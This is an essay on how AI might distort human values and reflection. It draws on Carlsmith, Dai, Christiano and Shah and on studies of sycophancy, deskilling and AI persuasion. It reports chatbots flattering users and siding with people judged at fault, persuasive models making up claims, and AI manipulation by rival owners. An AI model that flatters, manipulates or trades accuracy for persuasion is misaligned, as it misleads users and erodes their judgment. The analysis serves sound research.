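Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question on which the evidence is otherwise evenly balanced. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all five say yes, each answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The combined odds are about 69 to 1, which justifies about 98.6% confidence. But if the models always make the same mistakes, the other four answers add no evidence to the first, and the justified confidence is only 70%.

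People won't know which of these situations they are in. If they start out thinking the two are equally likely, unanimous agreement justifies only about 74% confidence, because agreement is evidence of shared errors. Five independent models would all agree only about 17% of the time, whereas five models with identical errors would always agree. Even if people start out thinking there is only a 10% chance that the errors are shared, unanimous agreement justifies about 87% confidence.

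Shared errors are quite likely, since AI companies train their models on much of the same text and often use similar methods to collect human ratings. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI will pick up human intuitions from human data, but that is also a reason to expect the systems to inherit the same human mistakes. Researchers can measure how often models are wrong together on questions with known answers. Disputed philosophical questions have no known answers, so researchers can't directly measure shared errors on them or know that each model is 70% reliable. They can try to make the models more independent, for instance by training them on texts from different traditions. If this worked, the models would agree less often, but their agreement would be stronger evidence that they were right.

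### Carlsmith's human-like philosophy

The schemes above aim at correct answers, whereas Carlsmith aims at what he calls human-like philosophy, the sort that people would endorse on reflection. He thinks AI will need it to handle distribution shift, a change from the kinds of case someone learned from to kinds they have never met. For example, people learn what honesty requires from ordinary conversations, but an AI that knows far more than its listeners will have to apply the concept in situations no person has faced. Philosophers do something similar when they test a theory of knowledge or right action on unusual cases.

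Carlsmith doubts that there is always a correct way to extend a concept. For example, people who ask whether they may use pigs in medical experiments may find that their moral views can develop in several directions. They may still want AI to develop those views as they would, even if they can't say how that is. If so, teaching an AI philosophy would be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing it up in a culture. Carlsmith acknowledges that people also differ in how they reflect, and he leaves open whose way the AI should follow.

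He separates an AI's capability to do this kind of philosophy from its disposition to do it. He expects capability to come eventually with general intelligence, though perhaps too late to help with the earliest dangerous systems. Disposition worries him more. A superintelligent AI asked whether a certain way of talking to people is manipulative could accurately predict what they would conclude after careful thought, but still act on some other standard. Better capability tests would not reveal this problem, because the AI would be capable of doing the philosophy well.

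Carlsmith does not think an AI's concepts have to match people's exactly. Two honest people may have slightly different ideas of honesty and still agree in every case that matters, and an AI with a somewhat alien idea of honesty could agree with them too. The match has to be closer in borderline cases, where small differences between concepts change the verdict, and he thinks questions about manipulation will often be borderline. But he rejects the demand that developers solve philosophy, or even identify the procedure that would solve it, before they build powerful AI. He says they need to take the next few steps well, and that people have never known where they were heading beyond that.

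Developers could begin much of the research he suggests now. They could collect examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, preferably by people who had to apply a principle to a new case in real life and not only in academic papers. They could also train related skills, such as the calibrated judgement of good forecasters. Leading philosophers would evaluate work that they could not have produced, and scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, would take the evaluation further. He also wants researchers to experiment on reflection itself by letting an AI revise its own ethical views, or even modify itself, in a secure setting and seeing where it ends up. Tools for examining a model's internal workings might show whether it reached its conclusions by a process that people trust.

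The experiments on reflection seem especially useful, because they could reveal instability even if nobody knows the right answer. If the same model reached opposite views on digital minds in two runs that differed only in the order of the readings, its developers would learn that its conclusions were fragile. But a model that reached the same view every time might still be wrong.

Dai objected to Carlsmith's proposals, saying that human feedback is slow and expensive, that human evaluations are unsafe once a superhuman system is optimising for them, and that scalable oversight has produced underwhelming results so far. He added that an AI might appear competent while lacking an important part of human philosophy that nobody had thought to test. He also argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers contradict each other so often. Developers would have to either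 impose their own tradition on everyone else or have AI reproduce the whole range of traditions, errors included, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Another commenter thought it could be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, because several philosophers reject the method.

Dai later saw one narrow way out of a world in which AI surpasses people at most things but remains bad at philosophy. The AI systems might recognise this weakness, understand its implications, and support a pause in further development. He expects them to also lack this insight by default, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to train than philosophical competence.

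## How well-meaning AI could corrupt values by accident

An AI that knew it was weak at philosophy could still corrupt people's values while trying to help them. Values are corrupted when they change in a way that a sound reflection procedure would not endorse. Dai thinks this could happen even if the AI was aligned in Christiano's sense. Dai calls this one of two neglected problems, the other being deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve someone else.

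He argues that people formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances, living lives of ordinary length among other humans, with limited power over the world and themselves. AI could quickly give them choices, powers and arguments far outside that range. Their moral development might not keep up, and their judgments in the new situations could be close to random. A helpful AI would then treat those judgments as instructions.

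Suppose an AI invents a treatment that would end a widow's grief for her husband but leave her memories of him intact. Nobody has ever had to make this choice. She would say yes if the AI asked whether she would like the pain to stop, but no if it asked whether she would like to stop missing him. The AI asks the first question, she says yes, and it arranges the treatment. Afterwards she is content and sees no reason to undo it.

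Dai mentions several other ways this could happen. AI could invent products that are irresistible to some parts of human motivation, such as much more addictive games and social media. When someone asks for help with a moral question, it could sincerely offer an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. If everyone could take recreational drugs with no side effects, people might never check whether this was the life they had wanted. Dai grants that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI, but he expects AI to make them much worse if, as he fears, it speeds up technology more than philosophy.

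### The comparison with machine learning

Dai based the argument on two known weaknesses of machine learning systems. One is distribution shift, where a system meets inputs unlike those it was trained on. A system that learned to recognise pedestrians in daylight, for example, may miss them at night. The other is the adversarial example, an input that someone found by searching for one the system gets wrong. An image classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a dog after changes too slight for people to notice.

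An AI could make a similar search without meaning any harm, just by looking for whatever its user likes best. Suppose it considers 1,000 possible changes to her life, all equally good for her. Of these, 900 are familiar, and her ratings of them have random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. The other 100 are so strange that her errors have a standard deviation of three points. On average, she will overrate her favourite familiar change by about 1.6 points and her favourite strange one by about 7.5. An AI that picks the change she rates highest will therefore almost always pick a strange one, although it is no better than the rest. These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever someone searches widely using a judge whose errors are larger in unfamiliar cases.

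Dai suggests that many ineffective charities already work like adversarial examples, because they appeal to the part of the brain that estimates how much we are helping. He says the comparison also changed how he sees people. He had thought they behaved well apart from rare bugs, but came to think they probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly in the situations all around it.

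One reader asked how a value system could be wrong about itself. A classifier that calls a cat a dog is wrong because the photograph shows a cat, but unless moral realism is true, there seems to be nothing comparable to check a person's values against. The reader also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai replied that he had no formal account, but that a value someone holds because a cosmic ray hit their brain seems more arbitrary than one they learned as a child or can support with a deep argument. Random answers about strange situations seem closer to the value caused by the cosmic ray. He also accepted that some situations may be so alien that people can't evaluate them at all.

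The widow's case suggests a reply that doesn't depend on moral realism. Her two answers conflict, so at least one of them misrepresents what she wants. This shows that her judgment is unreliable, but not which answer to trust. A firm preference that a different description would have reversed is more dangerous than indifference. If she were indifferent, an AI could see that she had no preference to act on.

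People may take a long time to notice that their values are misfiring, so an AI that models them accurately could still repeat their mistakes. The widow might recognise her mistake after a year of reflection, but she makes the decision in an afternoon, and an AI that perfectly predicted her answer that afternoon would reproduce the mistake. Another reader's objection overlooks this delay. The reader argued that nobody can solve the problem if people can never tell when their values are misfiring, and that the problem is harmless if they can, because an AI that models them accurately can tell too.

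Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's intuitive value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but he pointed out that people can also reason explicitly and should be able to notice when a case is unfamiliar. Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right judgments, given enough time and friendly discussion, but perhaps only for a small fraction of people. In the shorter run it can fail too, because some wrong arguments are very persuasive. Dai thought that checking instinct against reflection often protects people from human persuaders, with exceptions such as Nazism and cults. But this check can fail when people want a conclusion to be true, and it probably wouldn't withstand much stronger optimisation.

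Shah mostly agreed about persuasive arguments, but he noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data. This is a good reason to expect people to be more robust than classifiers, although the best evidence for it comes from fields such as engineering, where mistakes are easier to detect than in ethics.

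Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, and said that few researchers dispute it. He didn't emphasise the analogy because the details of the problem and the available remedies seemed quite different. He didn't list the differences there, but one is that engineers can show a classifier thousands of altered images of cats with the correct labels, while nobody has correct labels for the widow's choice. Another is that she can ask for a month to think or talk to her sister, which a classifier can't do. The analogy is therefore more useful as a reason to distrust people's judgments about strange choices than as a guide to improving them.

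### When asking for guidance changes the person

Dai argues that if an AI takes the precaution of asking people before it does anything important, the question itself may do damage. He compares a person to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes, confused about its own goals, and safety-tested only on a very narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful system can't safely ask such a person about just any action it is considering. It would have to break the decision into smaller questions that the person could handle, then infer what they would say about the whole if they could consider it safely. If it did this badly, it could change the person or draw the wrong conclusion about what they would approve.

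To ask the widow about the treatment, the AI has to describe it, and the description may create a wish she didn't have before. It could try several descriptions, but each might affect how she hears the next. It could predict her answers without asking, but it would learn only that her answer depends on the wording, as Carlsmith feared, and it would still have to choose the wording.

Shah thought that an AI could widen its range of action gradually. It could learn which decisions to make itself and which to take to people, much as good employees know what to take to a manager. People would answer its questions cautiously and deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large impact. This would probably prevent many accidents, because people would face unfamiliar choices more slowly. Under Shah's proposal, they would only need to recognise which actions need more thought, not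 judge every possible action correctly.

Caution also has drawbacks. Dai thinks a very conservative AI might be too indecisive to act or make many poor choices because they seem safe, while a less conservative one might corrupt its user despite trying hard not to. Groups with careful systems could also lose out to groups with reckless ones. Carrying on as before is safe only if current behaviour is acceptable. Dai gives the example of a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering and might conclude that all her resources should go to preventing the settlement of space. By her standards, every year her AI spends on ordinary business is a serious and irreversible loss.

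If the AI never mentions the treatment, the widow may endure years of pain that she would, on reflection, have chosen to end. A trial week would be a sensible compromise for many choices, but it is less suitable for this one, because after a week without grief she may no longer have any reason to want it back.

### Sycophancy in present-day systems

No AI offers a treatment like this, but chatbots already do something similar and milder: they tend to agree with users or flatter them, which is called sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that a 2025 update had made GPT-4o "overly flattering or agreeable", and says it has since fixed the problem. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist gave a newer version of ChatGPT opposite opinions in separate conversations. When he said social media had made people happier, it agreed with part of the claim. When he said social media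 had made them lonelier, it answered "Broadly, yes". Both answers included sensible qualifications, and one informal test is weak evidence.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models for sycophancy. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. When one person asked about leaving rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

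The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI response that either supported or criticised them. Those who read the supportive response felt more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale, and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. The sycophantic version raised their sense of being right by about one point and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. Participants also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues published a version in *Science* in 2026 that has three experiments and 2,405 participants, with the same conclusion.

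In the first experiment, the comparison response told people they were wrong, so the difference combines the effects of flattery and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. For three weeks, the study's 1,364 American participants discussed personal dilemmas with one of these AIs or with a third that challenged them, except for a control group that used no AI. The dilemmas involved questionable behaviour, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that flattery could do harm.

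The sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility compared with the neutral one, and people who used it felt no more certain of their views. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. These results suggest that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism in their comparison group, though the two teams did not measure exactly the same things.

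The three-week study did find changes in people's relationships. Participants with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for participants with the neutral AI. The sycophantic AI group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with other people. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that friends and relatives can correct an AI's distortions by disagreeing, so people who turn to them less lose a safeguard. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether anyone's judgment got worse as a result.

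Letting users choose might not help. When 500 people tried all three systems without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in everyday tasks. Participants rated an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and the most sycophantic version 4.47. An AI that spoke to people the way they wanted, in the everyday sense of wanting, would flatter many of them.

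Warnings may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic, and others saw a banner that also stated the harms. The labels changed what participants thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. This is some evidence against relying on Shah's defence, because an explicit reason to be suspicious didn't protect people. But reading a banner takes much less effort than the careful reasoning he had in mind.

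There is also some evidence that changes in moral judgment can outlast the conversation that caused them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 young adults discussed short descriptions of wrongdoing with a chatbot. Where participants had judged the acts harshly, the chatbot argued for leniency, and their average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale. Two weeks later it was 6.8 among the 47 who returned. The chatbot had been instructed to persuade them, so the influence was not accidental. It also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, although the researchers say further analyses ruled out this explanation.

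### Losing practice at reasoning

AI could also affect people's values indirectly, by weakening the reasoning they need to notice a mistake. The best evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026), which reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants. People did better on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they had AI, but when they then had to work without it, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they get less experience of working through difficulties.

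In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Participants asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and their earlier scores overstated their ability. People who made more effort on their own improved more. The researchers estimated each person's initial ability, but participants chose whether to ask, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

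Surveys point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. *PAUSE* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 666 people in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. It also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, studies that measure people only once don't establish that anyone's skills have declined. People who dislike analysing things may use AI more.

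Earlier fears of this kind have a mixed record. A 2011 study, discussed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, but parts of that result have repeatedly failed to replicate. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, but few people now think literacy made humans less intelligent.

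Philosophy may still be a harder case than arithmetic. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI produced large learning gains overall, but smaller gains or losses in higher-order skills. A student who has forgotten long division can check one calculator against another, but someone who has lost the habit of questioning moral arguments has no such check, since a second AI may share the first one's mistakes.

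The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks, so none shows what happens to reflection over years. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. Most of the tasks had right answers or concerned private quarrels, and none of the experiments tracked where participants' views on a philosophical question settled. Someone who feels vindicated by a chatbot may still apologise months later. The results make it more plausible that AI can weaken habits that good reflection depends on, but they don't show how much this would change the endpoint of anyone's deliberation.

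### Would a capable AI foresee the harm?

The reader who questioned whether values can be wrong also gave a reason for optimism. If Dai doesn't want his values corrupted and can foresee the danger, a superintelligent AI aligned with him will foresee it too and try hard to avoid it. Shah made the related point that an AI could learn from history that power corrupts and that people dislike having their weaknesses exploited. If it also knew how a new technology would affect people, it could probably tell whether they would welcome the effect.

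This argument is strong because an AI that can transform people's lives should also be unusually good at predicting the results. An AI that could invent the widow's treatment could probably predict that her answer would depend on the question. It could tell her so and suggest that she wait.

But it would do this only if she wanted to guard against such mistakes, or if its designers had made it do so anyway. Dai points out that many people don't share his concern, and that under some approaches to alignment their AI systems wouldn't either. Someone certain that his values are correct may see no reason to protect them from flattery. Dai thinks this indifference is probably a mistake, which a good adviser could help to correct.

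An AI also can't work out from good predictions alone which changes count as corruption. Before the treatment, the widow might be horrified to learn that she would stop missing her husband, but afterwards she would be glad of it. Shah's test is whether people would welcome the effect, and here the answer depends on when the widow is asked. One commenter noted that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. The commenter also expected that, as AI becomes part of everything people do, it will become harder and harder to work out what they would have valued without it. Shah conceded that some future dangers may be unlike anything in the past, and said he didn't know how to deal with those.

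Sycophancy is another problem that greater intelligence may not solve. AI companies already know about it, but Cheng and colleagues argue that these companies have little incentive to reduce it because it keeps people using their products, and that training on users' approval can make it worse. A more capable model trained the same way might flatter people more skilfully.

Dai therefore wants AI that can help with philosophical questions at least as well as technical ones, so that a user could ask whether a technology was likely to corrupt her and how to use it safely. Shah expected the solutions to come mostly from people, such as laws or norms that rule out the most dangerous options until people have thought about them. He was weakly optimistic that humanity would manage this, partly because the public tends to be cautious about new things. Dai asked whether the same reasoning would have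 justified putting off alignment research when AI was new, on the assumption that people would agree to stop building it.

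## Persuasion and manipulation

The AI that offered the widow her treatment had nothing to gain from her answer. Other AI systems will work for companies, campaigns and governments that want people to reach a particular conclusion, and some may pursue goals of their own. These systems could influence people by giving them reasons, persuading them or manipulating them.

Suppose a voter is deciding whether to support a law against deleting AI companions. A researcher tells her the best evidence for and against the view that companions can suffer. He would do this whichever side the evidence favoured, so he is giving her reasons. A campaigner for the law tells her only the evidence in its favour. Everything he says is true and she knows which side he is on, but he chose it for its effect on her vote, so he is persuading her.

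A second campaigner secretly writes lines for the voter's companion, which tells her that it is afraid to die. This is manipulation, meaning influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. Whether a message is manipulative depends on more than its words. If the first campaigner had posed as a neutral researcher, his true but one-sided evidence would have exploited her trust.

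A third campaigner shows her a genuine recording of a companion begging its owner not to delete it. Some people would call this manipulative, because the recording works through pity and would move her just as much if the companion felt nothing. Others would answer that pity is one of the ways people notice suffering, so a voter who read only a dry description would be less well informed. Philosophers disagree about emotional appeals in general, and even an agreed definition of manipulation might not settle this case. The recording shows the voter something she ought to know if companions can suffer, but it misleads her if they can't, however sincere the campaigner is. So she may have to answer the question she is deliberating about before she can tell whether someone is manipulating her.

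### An AI that foresees the reaction

Carlsmith thinks people care so much about not being manipulated that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated humans. He also thinks philosophers understand manipulation poorly. People have been able to live with this gap in understanding partly because human persuaders can't predict their listeners very well. Carlsmith expects highly capable AI to predict and control people's responses much better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers.

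Suppose the voter's AI adviser knows that she will support the law if it first tells her about the companions' pleas, and oppose the law if it first tells her how developers trained them to plead. If it asks which she would like to hear first, the wording of the question will decide her answer, as it would for the widow. If it says nothing, she will follow the last advertisement she saw, so the adviser knows how she will vote whatever it does. Carlsmith adds that there may be no time to ask, and that people may not understand the question. He imagines a superintelligence wondering whether an exchange that involves a million bots and a very complex data structure counts as manipulation.

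This argument shows that a very capable AI can't avoid knowingly influencing people, but not that it has to manipulate them. A surgeon may know that patients agree to an operation more readily when told that 90 in 100 survive than when told that 10 in 100 die, but she can give them both figures. Similarly, the AI can give the voter both accounts, tell her that her answer seems to depend on the order, and ignore its own view of the law when it chooses its words. It still needs some standard for choosing them, and people haven't agreed on one. One possible standard is whether the voter could afterwards answer the best objections to her view.

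Carlsmith expects a concept such as honesty to guide an AI more reliably if it regulates the AI's behaviour than if the AI tries to maximise it, because maximising tends to lead to strange borderline cases. A ban on manipulation could regulate behaviour in this way, but he notes that bans have borderline cases too. An AI told to win votes without manipulating anyone would tend to find the most effective tactic that the ban didn't cover.

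### Rivals who do it on purpose

The second neglected problem Dai identifies is the deliberate corruption of people's values. He expects a world with many AI systems, some unaligned and others aligned with rival owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use AI to change other people's values for his own benefit, even if they lost more than he gained.

Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure success. An attacker's AI can send a message, check whether the target has adopted the belief or started to behave as the attacker wants, and learn from the result. A defender's AI has to learn to tell manipulation from useful information, and it has no comparable way to check whether it has done so correctly.

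The voter could refuse all outside messages, including those from friends, who might be repeating what someone else's AI told them. But she would then miss the arguments she needs to improve her views. People who are certain of their values don't have this problem. Dai's example is people who only want to maximise the glory of their god. They see no need for further moral development, so they can tell their AI to block any message that might change their values. Dai can't do the same, because he is uncertain about his values. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list that Dai began and Daniel Kokotajlo took over, describes a similar advantage for AI systems with definite goals, which are relatively easy to defend against value corruption.

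This difference could change a whole society even if the people who are certain have no good arguments. Suppose 10% of people are completely certain of a view and block everything that might change their minds, while the other 90% remain open. If the first group converts 2% of the remaining open people each year and nobody leaves it, it will include about 51% of the population after thirty years. These numbers are invented, and real converts sometimes leave, but AI that filtered their messages could make leaving rarer.

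Certainty doesn't protect people from every attack. A man who cares only about the glory of his god still needs to know how to promote it, and an attacker could deceive him about that without changing his values. Blocking outside influence also preserves any mistakes he has already made. Still, Dai seems right that an open-minded person is more vulnerable to attempts to change their values.

People with good intentions may also take part in such a contest. Dai said he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. His opponents could reason the same way. One reader compared the situation to an arms race and thought it more important to avoid it than to look for a defence. Dai hoped that AI systems might learn to cooperate very well, perhaps by merging in a way that each side could verify. But the terms of a merger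 would probably reflect each side's prior strength, which would again put uncertain people at a disadvantage.

### Can a defender recognise manipulation?

Christiano was more hopeful about defence because he thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. This is clearest when an attacker's AI generates many messages and picks the one it expects to work best, because an equally sophisticated defender can make the same prediction. The defender's AI could then warn its user or filter the message out. It could also explain the error if the message contained a false claim, or help the user follow her chosen policy on threats if it contained a threat.

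He supported this with a simple model in which X is the judgment the voter would reach after ideal deliberation and X′ is the judgment she actually reaches. Her AI observes X′ and acts on its best guess about X. An attacker sends her a message designed to distort X′. If her AI has all the attacker's information, it can allow for the distortion by treating X′ as weaker evidence about X. The attacker then can't push the AI's guess in a direction he can predict.

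Christiano listed several complications: nobody has defined the ideal process, an AI that defers to its user does more than treat her opinions as evidence, and an attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. The model also protects only the AI's guess. The voter still believes X′, and if she casts the vote herself, she will vote based on X′. The model also assumes that both sides have equally good AI, so it is less reassuring for someone whose rivals can afford a better system.

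Dai had in mind a subtler attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about ethics. The attacker's AI optimises the conversation to convince the target of a false philosophical claim that neither she nor her AI can recognise as false. Suppose both sides' systems predict that the recording of the pleading companion will raise the voter's support for the law from 40% to 60%. To judge whether the voter has learned something or been misled, the defender needs an account of good deliberation as well as this prediction. Dai thinks that defending people against AI persuasion may therefore require solving metaphilosophy, and he doubts that this can happen in time without a long pause in AI development.

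He also considered a filter that models what an uncompromised person would naturally say and flags anything unusual. If Dai changed his mind in an unexpected direction, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would make Christiano's AI suspicious of him. People might keep their most surprising conclusions to themselves, and moral progress would depend on which views the filters treated as normal. If the early filters were poor, people might never be able to improve them together, because any suggested change could itself be an attack. Christiano preferred to judge the likely effects of a message directly instead of guessing whether someone had corrupted the speaker. He was more worried that people would keep arguing online and tell their AI not to protect them.

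### The best of 1,000 messages

It is hard to tell a good argument from a manipulative one partly because the same message can be both. Suppose an attacker's AI writes 1,000 messages and sends the most persuasive one. Each message's persuasive force is the sum of two parts, sound reasons and tricks, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

The highest of 1,000 values drawn from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Since reasons and tricks contribute equally to a message's force, the most forceful of 1,000 messages is expected to be 3.24/√2, or about 2.3, standard deviations above average on each. The voter therefore receives a message with unusually good reasons and unusually effective tricks. If the AI had chosen the message with the soundest reasons, she could have expected reasons 3.24 standard deviations above average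 and average tricks. If tricks vary three times as much as reasons, the most forceful message is expected to be about 3.1 standard deviations above average on tricks and only 1.0 on reasons.

An AI that looks only for what persuades people can combine good reasons with manipulative tricks, even if it has no wish to deceive. A defender against manipulation can't dismiss such a message as empty, because its reasons are better than most. The defender could remove the tricks if it could score them separately from the reasons, but it would need an account of good deliberation to do that.

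Christiano discussed a similar attack, in which the AI writes a few plausible things a person might say and picks the one that most favours some conclusion. He expected a defender to become suspicious after several such messages, because their errors would all push in the same direction. In the model, an honest writer produces a message as forceful as the one the AI typically picks only about once in 1,700 attempts, so even two or three would look odd. But a conclusion supported by excellent reasons would also produce a run of forceful messages. The defender doesn't see the messages the attacker discarded, so it may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the defender doesn't.

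### What makes AI persuasive

Researchers have already built systems that select messages in this way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants in the main groups rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

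For some conversations, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, but commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. One small open-source model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. So a rival might not need the most advanced AI to persuade people effectively.

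The developers' training also made a large difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points, and tailoring messages to the individual added less than 1. Of the eight strategies they tested, telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told it to be as persuasive as it could.

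Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, according to an automated check that the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers' ratings. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a model eventually runs out of accurate evidence and starts "making up claims".

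The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become detectably more persuasive. The false claims may therefore be a by-product of trying to say as much as possible. A defence that filtered them out might leave the message about as persuasive as before.

One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

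### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people who had good reasons to try hard. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The first three concerned British policies, and the researchers measured how much opinions changed compared with a control group that discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

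Some of the human persuaders came from a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants. Others were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Some returned for a later experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place.

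| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

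This finding doesn't show how far the AI persuaded people by giving them reasons. Each claim may have added a little support, or a long conversation may have been more likely to include the one argument that mattered to the listener. But people may also have taken the number of claims as a sign that the case was strong, without weighing them. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Listeners also seemed largely unable to detect falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied.

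In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

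The experiments are good evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people in short typed conversations with paid volunteers, because the human persuaders had plenty of help. But the conversations lasted only about 14 minutes, and the human persuaders were strangers to the participants. A friend or a doctor might do better, and AI might do worse with people who would never agree to such a conversation.

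### Does the truth have an advantage?

If true claims were much easier to defend than false ones, better persuaders on every side might still lead people towards the truth. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments using questions about science, probability and logic. For example, participants had to say whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half its day-ten size on day five or day nine. After answering and stating their confidence, they discussed some of the questions with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

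When participants were 50% confident in an answer that the AI opposed, the AI was only about one percentage point more likely to change their minds if it argued for the truth than if it argued for a false answer. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. Almost all of this increase came from participants who started with the right answer, who were harder to persuade the more confident they were. Among participants who started with a wrong answer, the confident ones were only slightly harder to persuade than the unsure ones.

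In an experiment that compared AI with human advisers, the humans succeeded on the last question 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap was smaller for AI, though the experiment wasn't precise enough to show that the two gaps differed. AI may be able to defend false answers that people find hard to defend.

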